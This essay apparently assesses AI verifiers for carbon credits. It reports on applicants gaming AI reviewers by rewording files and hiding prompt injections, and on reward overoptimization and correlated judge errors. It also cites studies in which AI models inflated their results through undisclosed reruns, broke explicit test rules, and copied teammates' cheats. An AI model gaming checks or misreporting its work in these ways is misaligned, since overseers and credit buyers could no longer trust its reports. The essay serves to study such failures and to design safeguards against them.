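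Chuang and colleagues argue that a language-model judge shouldn't be expected to recognise invented achievements, because company officers have to sign the disclosures. The allegations about C-Quest's founder suggest that signatures may do little to prevent false claims.

In 2025, Chuang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported real-world greenwashing with language models. But companies will have more incentive to try it if AI scores start to matter. In *Chitchat with AI*, Hang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score 11 years of CDP answers and suggested that regulators could use such scores to choose whom to audit. A company could then avoid an audit by raising its score. Hang and colleagues also say that the field lacks rigorous tests of whether these scores are consistent and reproducible.

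### Trying until a file passes

An applicant who can try again doesn't need to know why a file failed. If a verifier wrongly approves a bad file with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one approval in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance of approval on each try, is 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one approval and 22 tries give 90%. The applicant can submit the same text each time, as long as the verifier's answers to it vary.

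Changing the file each time and keeping the best version is more effective. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 rejected conference papers by rewriting only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. In most of the tests, a language model wrote 20 versions over five rounds, and each round built on the version with the best average score so far.

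The researchers then compared eight AI reviews of each original paper with eight of the final version. About 38% of the papers scored significantly higher after rewriting, gaining an average of 1.31 points out of ten with one reviewer model and 0.88 with another. Chance alone would produce a significant increase for about 5% of papers, or up to 14% if success with any of the three rewriting strategies counted. One strategy allowed exaggerated claims, so not every gain came from wording alone.

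The process cost about $1 and took five minutes per paper. Versions written for one model often worked on another, and on the same model with different instructions. A developer might therefore be able to practise on a public model, even if the registry keeps its own model secret and limits resubmissions. The registry would see only the final file, not the failed attempts.

If developers do this, the scores of submitted files should rise over time without a similar improvement in independent inspection results. Rising scores alone would not be enough evidence of gaming, because Verra's reviewers already send files back for correction, and many of the resulting changes are real improvements. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for scientific papers, where feedback from a language model can lead authors to correct mistakes but also to exploit the model's preferences.

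It isn't yet clear how often manipulation changes official decisions. Wang and colleagues found limited evidence that it does, perhaps because people still make most of these decisions. The AAAI-26 conference, for example, gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review, but the reviews contained no score or recommendation. Applicants would benefit more directly from manipulating an AI verifier that decided whether to issue credits.

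### Instructions that only the model reads

Some authors have tried a cruder method called prompt injection, hiding instructions to a language model inside a document. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 manuscripts on a public preprint site that contained such instructions. Some of the instructions were just to give a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

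The hidden instructions consistently favoured the authors, so according to the paper they were not, as authors might claim, a trap for reviewers who used AI without permission. Some authors may have copied them without much thought, though. The 18 cases don't give a rate, and they may be only a small part of the total, since authors can delete hidden instructions after review and before publication.

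The practice has continued. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported hidden instructions in a preprint and in a published biomechanics paper. Taylor & Francis has since retracted the biomechanics paper and said the study had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Techdirt's *prompt injection* page describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who was caught hiding instructions in court filings in 2026 and then hid more.

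These cases show that people will try to manipulate an AI evaluator even when they can't be sure anyone is using one. The cases don't show that the attempts worked. Wang and colleagues report that some AI reviewers are still highly vulnerable to hidden instructions, while others resist them much better.

Carbon developers submit long documents that a language model could read in full while a human reviewer skims them, so somebody will probably try hiding instructions in them too. But this is risky for a developer with a valuable project. Nick Brown, the researcher who found the preprint, used an ordinary text search, and the purpose of the hidden text was hard to deny. Rewording is harder to punish because it looks like normal editing.

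### Falsified evidence

A developer who can falsify the evidence, as C-Quest's staff allegedly did with survey results, doesn't need to influence the model at all.

Falsified evidence appears to have done more damage in a German scheme. The German Environment Agency issued carbon credits for projects that reduced emissions from oil production, for example by collecting gas that an oilfield would otherwise burn off. Oil companies could use the credits to meet their climate targets in Germany. DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024), an investigation with the broadcaster ZDF, identified at least 16 Chinese projects that were probably fraudulent. Only new installations qualified for credits, but in almost all of these projects somebody had presented an existing installation as new.

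The documents for one project in Xinjiang listed September 2020 as the start of construction, but satellite images showed that the site, including its large gas tanks, already existed in 2019. The agency had three employees for these projects and relied on paperwork from private auditors. According to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lawyers working for the agency found grounds for suspicion in 45 of the 66 projects in China. Prosecutors are investigating three audit firms, none of which has admitted intentional wrongdoing.

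An AI verifier that only read the files might well have approved them, as the officials did. One that compared construction dates with old satellite images could have caught this type of fraud much earlier and at little expense. Developers would then have a reason to falsify data that satellite images can't check, such as how much gas a plant collects.

In *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*, a September 2024 press release, the German Environment Agency's president said that satellite images and paper reviews were often not enough to uncover and prove abuse. Applicants withdrew seven of the eight certificate requests after the agency confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened to inspect the sites. When the agency asked 21 projects to allow visits, only five agreed without restrictions.

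The evidence on faked photographs is thin. Pardafas' *German Environment Agency Investigates Fraudulent Climate Projects in China*, published on a small news site, reports that the suspect projects used fabricated data, including fake images. The agency's press release about the eight refusals doesn't mention fake images. Image generators make fake photographs easy to produce, so an AI verifier that accepts a picture of a stove in a kitchen as proof of its use would probably receive fakes. This is an inference, not a documented case of carbon fraud.

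Fabricated evidence has deceived AI reviewers in experiments. In one described by Wang and colleagues, language models gave favourable reviews to machine-written papers that reported experiments nobody had run. The closest real-world evidence on falsifying sensor records is the tampering with air-pollution monitors in China.

If it became easier to fabricate data, a verifier's approval would be weaker evidence that a file is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files contain invented data, and the verifier flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 honest files. Of the 875 files that pass, 20 (2.3%) contain invented data. Now suppose developers use language models to invent more realistic data, and the verifier flags only 10 of the 100 dishonest files and the same 45 honest ones. Of the 945 files that pass, 90 (9.5%) contain invented data, barely below the 10% among all the files.

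A registry could check for this by sending people to a random sample of the households or sites behind both passed and flagged files. If the passed files are false almost as often as the flagged ones, the verifier is no longer detecting the fraud.

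## How could an AI verifier score well while certifying falsehoods?

An AI verifier could certify false claims even if every applicant were honest. Its builders need some measure of success to train and judge it, but for most projects nobody knows the right number of credits. If they use past certificates as that measure, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the errors in them.

Such a model has inherited its bias from the data. Training can also cause optimisation error by improving a score that only partly tracks the truth. Deliberate deception requires the model to have information that contradicts its report and to produce the report in order to mislead. The offset record makes inherited bias very likely, and experiments have repeatedly produced optimisation error. In recent tests, AI models have also inflated their results after recognising that they were doing so, although it's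 unclear whether they meant to deceive anyone.

### Training on inflated certificates

Suppose five forest projects really saved 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 hectares, and the registry certified four times as much for each. A model that reproduces the certified figures exactly has no error when measured against them, but its over-crediting ratio is 4.

An accurate model would score poorly against the certified figures. Builders often judge a model by R², which is 1 when its predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average every time. The accurate model's R² is about −2.1, which is worse than the score of a model that answered "600 hectares" for every project, so its builders would probably discard it.

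More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a model learns by minimising its squared error, then for projects that look alike to it,

prediction ≈ average true saving + average certification error

More files cancel out random errors, but not errors that usually go in one direction. A model trained on 10,000 inflated files would reproduce the inflation more precisely than one trained on 100.

The registry could correct the model's answers by dividing them all by one number only if every certificate were too high by the same factor. The real ratio varies, and it tends to be worst for the largest forest projects. The aggregate ratio for forest credits is 10.7, so dividing them all by the mean ratio of 4.1 would still leave an aggregate ratio of about 2.6.

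*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Such a score would be good enough for choosing the better of two projects, but not for deciding how many tonnes to certify, as a registry must.

A language-model judge trained on past approvals would have a similar problem. Its training data would include all 95 over-credited projects that Giles and Coglianese studied as examples of good files. It would include few claims that auditors had refused, because those claims usually never reach the registry.

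Bad labels can also make a system drop good rules. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. In a carbon market, a rule might flag any project whose reference area was much easier to reach than the project. Each flag on a project the registry had approved would count as a mistake in the training data, so a process that kept only the rules that improved the score would drop the rule.

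Builders could remove much of the bias by training on the independent estimates instead. But those estimates cover only a few dozen forest projects, and estimates for the same project often conflict.

### Speed, disputes, agreement and retention

A registry might also judge a verifier by how well it works as a service. Each of these targets is reasonable in itself, but a verifier could meet all of them while certifying falsehoods.

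| Target | Verifier that would score best | Why false approvals don't lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One that approves every file at once | A wrong approval takes no longer than a right one |
| Few disputes | One that never refuses or reduces a claim | Developers dispute refusals, and buyers rarely discover that a credit is bad |
| Agreement with human reviewers | One that predicts each reviewer's decision | Reviewers' mistakes count as correct answers |
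| Client retention | One that is slightly more lenient than its rivals | The client is the developer who gains from the false approval |

The number of disputes can be especially misleading. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are inflated. A strict verifier refuses 240 of them and mistakenly refuses 20 accurate ones. If half of the refused developers complain, the registry receives 130 disputes. A lax verifier refuses only 40 of the inflated claims and the same 20 accurate ones, so the registry receives 30 disputes. The lax verifier certifies 260 inflated claims instead of 60, but draws less than a quarter as many disputes.

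Scoring a verifier by its agreement with human reviewers has the same problem as training it on old certificates. Suppose reviewers approve 79 of 100 files, about the share that Verra approved in 2024, but only 30 of those 79 deserve approval. A program that approves everything would agree with the reviewers on 79 files, while an accurate verifier would agree with them on only 51, the 30 that deserve approval and the 21 that both reject.

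A verifier can also learn to sound like an expert without getting better at the job. In an experiment that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* attributes to Wahi (2026), one change raised a score called "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the system mimicked vocabulary, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve. The same mimicry could fool a registry that compared a verifier's reasons with those in old audit reports.

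Choosing an AI verifier by client retention would recreate the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. A software company could test two versions each year and keep the one that more project developers renewed, which could lower the standard without any programmer intending it. If each annual update made the average approved claim 5% larger, that average would be 63% larger after ten years (1.05^10 = 1.63).

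Speed is the easiest of these targets to measure, and Verra already promotes its digital monitoring pilots with a 63-day review.

### Why good predictions can give bad credit

Suppose a registry ignores old certificates and trains a model to predict something satellites can measure, such as how much forest each project later loses. The model could predict this almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much forest each project saved.

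*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested how much these two abilities can differ. In the simulation, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain a fire spreading across a 64-by-64 grid. Each of these eight agents takes one of 20 possible actions at each step.

The simulator can produce the counterfactual that carbon markets lack. It can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and rerun the fire from there with one agent's action changed. Any difference in the result then comes from that action and not from luck.

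Moghaddasi trained neural networks called critics to predict the team's result from a given moment onwards. The critics' predictions also determine how much credit each action gets:

credit = predicted result with this action − average predicted result over the agent's 20 actions

The average gives more weight to actions that the agent is more likely to take. To measure the real credit, Moghaddasi replayed each of the 20 actions to the end of the fire under 16 sets of random events and made the same subtraction with the replayed results.

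| Critic | R² for the team's result | Error in predicted result | Error in credit | Size of measured credit | Credit error / measured credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 8.8 |
| B | 0.91 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.12 | 14.9 |
| C | 0.95 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 15.6 |
| D | 0.94 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.17 | 12.2 |

The errors and the measured credit are typical sizes (root mean squares), in thousandths of the simulator's reward unit. A critic that gave every action zero credit would have an error equal to the size of the measured credit. All four critics had errors 8.8 to 15.6 times larger.

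The critics could judge individual actions so badly because a single action has little effect on the result. For critic A, an R² of 0.95 and an error of 11.7 imply that results typically varied by about 55, while one action typically changed the result by 0.14. A critic can explain most of that variation from how far the fire has already spread, without learning anything about the actions. Most of the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another, but the remaining error of 1.26 is about nine times the effect of an action.

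A high R² can also hide large errors in forest credits. Suppose forest losses vary between projects with a standard deviation of 400 hectares. A model with an R² of 0.95 then has a typical error of 400 × √0.05, or about 89 hectares. The model forecasts the loss very well, but its typical error is nearly as large as the 100 hectares that the forest in the first section really saved.

A more basic problem is that a critic receives only the result of the action the agent took at each moment. Moghaddasi proves that if a model is free to predict anything, even a perfect fit to those results doesn't determine its predictions for the other 19 actions. Similarly, one model might predict that our forest would lose 300 hectares with its project and 400 without it, while another predicts 300 and 1,000. Both are exactly right about the loss satellites observe, but the first would credit the project with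 saving 100 hectares and the second with 700.

Real models have more evidence, because they can learn from other moments or from forests without projects, but this evidence was not enough for the critics. Moghaddasi examined 64 cases for each critic, and in 19 to 47 of them, all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay. The critic still assigned credit to those actions, much as registries issued credits for wind farms that investors would have built anyway.

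The errors also coincided with worse firefighting. Agents that all received the same team reward had an average burn score of 26.6%. Training agents on exact credit, which the simulator calculated by replaying one step, lowered the score to 20.9%, but agents trained on the critics' credit scored 27.0%. The errors involved no inflated labels or deception. The critics learned from correct results, but their training rewarded predicting the result rather than working out how much each agent contributed to it.

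### What a simulation can't settle

The 8.8 to 15.6 range is imprecise. With 16 replays per action, the measured credit was about as large as its own random error, which made the credit look bigger than it was. When Moghaddasi used 64 replays at earlier moments in the fire, the critics' errors were 20 to 42 times the measured credit. Moghaddasi also ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but even that was too few to establish whether the critic at least ranked the actions in the right order.

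The experiment covers four critics of one design in one simulated environment. Moghaddasi excluded four other training runs because their agents' behaviour had stopped changing. A method that estimates effects directly might do better, so other AI verifiers would not necessarily fail in this way. But the results show that a high R² is not enough evidence that a verifier works.

Carbon projects also can't replay the same random events with and without the project. When Moghaddasi used independent random events to simulate fires with and without a firefighting action, the variance of the one-step credit rose 934-fold. About 47% of the credit estimates became negative, although firefighting in this simulation could never increase the immediate burning. Comparing a project with other land is closer to using independent events, since a drought or a new road may affect only one of them. Matched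 plots share some events, though, such as national changes in beef prices.

Registries could simulate forests, but programmers would have to write rules for when people clear land, and those rules would amount to another baseline. A replay would correctly show what would have happened in the simulation, but not what would have happened in the forest.

### When a higher score means a worse verifier

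Optimising a flawed score often helps at first and does harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large model provided the "true" scores instead. Smaller models, called reward models, learned from up to 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher.

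Gao and colleagues then had a language model write *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As *n* grew, the reward model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. The true gain closely followed

true gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. The number α reflects how much real quality the score captures, and β reflects how quickly its flaws take over. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

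| Answers to choose from | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from six answers captured three quarters of the possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 did no better. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, also produced a rise and then a fall.

Random error in a score isn't enough to explain the fall. If the score is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, then on average

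true gain = gain in score × variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of noise)

When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, half of any improvement in the score is real and the rest is luck. True quality falls as scores rise only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring outputs.

This could happen if a registry trained a verifier to write reports that reviewers rated highly. At first, the verifier could earn better ratings by correcting its arithmetic and filling in missing data. After that, the easiest ways left to raise its ratings might be to word its reports more confidently and express fewer doubts about the baseline. Ratings would then keep rising while the reports became less accurate. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis in which the true score (here, the reports' accuracy) didn't always rise and then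 fall. Depending on the conditions, it could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

More recent research shows how much the amount of training data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the amount of optimisation (the *d*² of the earlier formula), *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit the data places on improvement by only 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

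Aouad and colleagues then tested a scaling law of this form using up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their experiments concern answers to general prompts, so the numbers don't carry over to carbon audits. But the limit is worrying for a market with so few trustworthy labels, because optimising beyond what the data can support can't help and may do harm.

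According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks each time. In a carbon market, new feedback might not even correct the original mistakes, because reviewers who couldn't recognise an inflated baseline in the first round probably wouldn't recognise it in later rounds.

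### Reports that look right

An AI verifier might have information that its evaluators lack. For example, it might infer from timber prices, road plans and company accounts that a landowner never meant to log. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has inferred rather than what its evaluators would accept.

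Two verifiers could have the same internal information, with one reporting what its calculations indicate and the other using them to predict, and then report, what a human evaluator would conclude from the file. The two give identical answers wherever the evaluators are right.

Suppose evaluators label 1,000 training files and get 50 wrong. A verifier that always reports the truth would match 950 labels, while one that always predicts the evaluators' labels correctly would match all 1,000, so training would favour the second. If someone removed the 50 wrong labels, both would score perfectly, and training would still not favour the truthful one. They would differ only later, on a file that fools people, such as a survey that reports broken stoves as working.

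A second visit can expose a wrong label about a stove, but not one about additionality, because no visit can show what would have happened without the offset project. A claim that the owner would otherwise have logged a forest, supported by a plausible barrier to conserving it, will look right whether or not it is true.

But a model may be no better than its evaluators at estimating what an owner would have done. In that case there is no hidden knowledge to elicit, and a false report may be a mistake rather than deception.

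### Models that inflate their own results

In one recent test, AI models' working notes contradicted the impression their reports gave. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

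Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. But both models inflated their reported results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and letting chance produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

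The same selection can inflate an unbiased baseline. Every score is correct, so someone who checked only the reported run would find nothing wrong.

According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. This goes beyond inherited bias or accidental error. The write-ups were misleading, but Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

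Tests of hacking skills provide more evidence that models break rules they have recognised. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model as a monitor to search records of these tests for actions that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI found that all five models it tested had cheated. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

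GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When AISI later asked the models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. Those answers could be deceptive, or they could reflect a looser reading of the rules.

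Cheating can make a score much higher than the ability it is supposed to measure. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks. Without a warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. In carbon terms, that is an over-crediting ratio of 1.6, and for some models it was as high as 5. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but did not eliminate it, so ignorance of the rules can't explain all the cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

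Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it as cheating. In one example, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of this behaviour may be carelessness rather than deception. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins this wide make it hard to rank the best models, but they can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

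None of Faisal's scenarios involve certification, so these rates don't predict how often an AI verifier would cheat on carbon files. A low rate also doesn't protect against inherited bias, because a model that never cheated but had learned faithfully from old certificates would still approve four credits for every real tonne.

Even counting how often models cheat is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. It instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This works only where somebody knows in advance what cheating would look like.

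If a registry used many AI agents, one agent's shortcut might also spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

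The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid's agents worked on tasks with automated checks and weren't judging other people's claims, but AI verifiers that could read one another's approved files would have a similar shared record. If one approved a weak baseline by copying the justification from an earlier file, the others might copy it too.

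## Which safeguards carry over to AI verifiers, and where do they differ from human auditors?

An AI verifier is much easier to test than a human auditor. A registry can run it on thousands of files that contain planted errors, keep an exact copy, and run that copy again when something goes wrong. But a flaw in the model can affect every file it checks, and a second model from another company often makes the same mistakes. In one experiment, nine language models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

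Most safeguards for human auditors still make sense because developers and software vendors have the same financial interests. Estimates of what would have happened without a project need a separate test. A registry can run the verifier on land that never had a project, where the correct estimate of carbon savings is zero. When researchers ran this test on one of the better methods, it still reported savings.

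### Planted errors and frozen copies

To learn how often a human auditor misses errors, a registry would have to pay for weeks of work on files with planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, because pollution varies on its own.

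Testing an AI verifier by planting errors in old files, such as a false construction date, takes very little effort. If the verifier catches all *n* planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Catching all of 30 planted errors rules out only miss rates above about 10%, while catching all of 3,000 rules out rates above about 0.1%. The test also needs files that somebody has checked thoroughly and found sound, because a verifier that rejected every file would catch every error.

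Planted errors have known answers, so this test doesn't rely on past approvals, which are a poor standard because they include inflated certificates. But it covers only the errors that somebody thought to plant. The registry also has to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, since a vendor that had seen them could tune its model to catch those errors and little else.

A registry that keeps a frozen copy of the verifier, with its instructions and data, can also investigate a bad decision. It can change one assumption in the file and see whether the answer changes. If it finds a flaw, it can run a corrected verifier on every file the old one approved. Human auditors would need years of work to repeat the 305 audits behind the 95 over-credited projects.

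An updated AI model is a new verifier and should pass the tests again before it approves anything. A registry that relies on a company's online model may not control when updates happen.

### One flaw in every file

Suppose 100 projects each actually save 100 hectares, and 20 audit firms check five projects each. If each firm has its own bias, typically 50 hectares in either direction, the biases partly cancel, and the estimated total is typically off by 11%. If one AI verifier with a bias of the same size checks all the projects, the estimated total is off by 50%. Human auditors didn't really have this advantage in carbon markets, because commercial pressure pushed them all in the same direction.

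A registry could ask several models and count votes, but this helps only if their mistakes differ. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

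Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. They agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a wrong answer may just be a minority opinion. But the nine models were also worth only two independent judges on a different test with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

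Newer models are more accurate, but they may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 judges. If each of two models is wrong with probability *p*, then

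chance that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore miss about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more diverse, but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

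Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of AI judge.

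None of these experiments involved carbon files, so the correlations could be higher or lower there. A registry can measure them on files with trusted answers. Until it has, it shouldn't treat unanimous approval by several language models as strong evidence. A satellite image or a site visit is probably a better second check than another model reading the same document.

### When related models write and judge the file

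A language-model judge may also favour text from a related model. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families made 9,312 judgements comparing answers written by models from the same families. No model judged its own answers.

Some model families write better answers than others, so Awuni and colleagues tested for favoritism by comparing different judges' ratings of the same family. The Qwen judge, for example, gave answers from Qwen models 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%. All four judges gave their own family more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

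Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. The models tested were also relatively small and old. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same tendency in judges that read images.

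An AI judge's relationship to the model it evaluates can be less obvious than a shared name. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text written by a relative of the judge. The average bias was 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the text belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series in the same family.

A company that sold developers a tool for writing project files and also sold registries a verifier could create this problem unintentionally. To test for it, a registry could have several models rewrite the same file without changing the facts, then check whether the verifier favors the version written by a model related to it. If the registry compares versions in pairs, it should run each comparison in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

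### Finding savings where there was no project

For a verifier that estimates counterfactuals, the closest equivalent of a planted error is a placebo test like those in the independent studies of forest projects.

*Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits* (Rau, Holland and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods of estimating forest clearing in 27 areas of tropical forest that resembled real project sites in size and remoteness but had no project. Each method estimated the clearing expected by 2021, as if a project had started in 2011. Three methods forecast the clearing using only data from before 2011, while the fourth used clearing measured after 2011 on matched land elsewhere.

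| Method | R² | Average error, ignoring direction (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the area's own past | 0.13 | 0.904 |
| Forecast from similar land in the region | 0.50 | 0.876 |
| Forecast from land that looked similar ten years earlier | 0.51 | 0.772 |
| Matched land, measured afterwards | 0.85 | 0.480 |

The errors are in percentage points of forest lost per year. Matched land was clearly the most accurate, but it overestimated clearing by an average of 0.297 points a year. Suppose a verifier with this bias examines a placebo area of 100,000 hectares, which has no offset project and loses 600 hectares of forest in a year. The verifier would predict a loss of 897 hectares and report that 297 were saved. At 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the registry would issue 148,500 credits.

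The average bias understates the problem, because a registry doesn't issue negative credits to areas where the verifier errs in the other direction. An area's false saving is its error if that is positive and zero otherwise, so across all the areas

average false saving = (average error ignoring direction + average bias) / 2

For matched land, the average false saving is (0.480 + 0.297) / 2, or about 0.39 points a year. The three forecasts underestimated clearing by averages of 0.213 to 0.847 points, so none could have produced an average false saving above (0.904 − 0.213) / 2, or about 0.35. Matched land, the most accurate method, would therefore have earned these areas the most false credits.

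This means that a registry should check a verifier's bias as well as its R², but it isn't a good reason to go back to forecasts. A forecast that is too low denies credits to real projects, and one based on the past will tend to be too high where clearing slows down.

The result also matters for the independent estimates of over-crediting. Swinfield and colleagues used a version of the same matching method and found a median saving of 0.18 points a year in 17 projects, which is smaller than the average bias in the placebo areas. Some of that saving may not be real, in which case over-crediting was worse than they estimated. But the two figures come from different forests, and 27 placebo areas are too few to measure the bias precisely, so subtracting the bias from the saving would not give a reliable estimate.

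Registries could estimate a verifier's bias on half of the placebo areas, correct for it, and check the correction on the other half. Rau and colleagues propose a public collection of such areas, split into a training set and a test set as in machine learning. A registry would still need to keep some areas secret, since vendors could tune a model to do well on a public test set.

A verifier can pass a placebo test and still fail on real projects, because developers choose sites partly for reasons that don't appear on maps. Land whose owners have applied to join a programme but haven't started yet would make a better test.

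### Random enrolment and simulated forests

Random enrolment keeps hidden reasons for joining from biasing the comparison between participants and non-participants. A registry could accept a group of applicants, draw lots to decide which start now and which start in five years, and compare how much forest the two groups lose in the meantime. If the early group loses 100 hectares less on average and the verifier reports an average saving of 180 hectares, the verifier is probably overestimating.

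This takes a lot of projects. If losses vary between forests with a standard deviation of 400 hectares, then with *n* forests in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of

400 × √(2/*n*)

To measure a saving of 100 hectares with a standard error of 50, the registry needs 128 forests in each group. Verra had only 93 registered forest projects in 2023. If past clearing explained three quarters of the variation, adjusting for it would reduce the number needed to 32 in each group. Stove programmes are easier to test because they can randomize among thousands of households.

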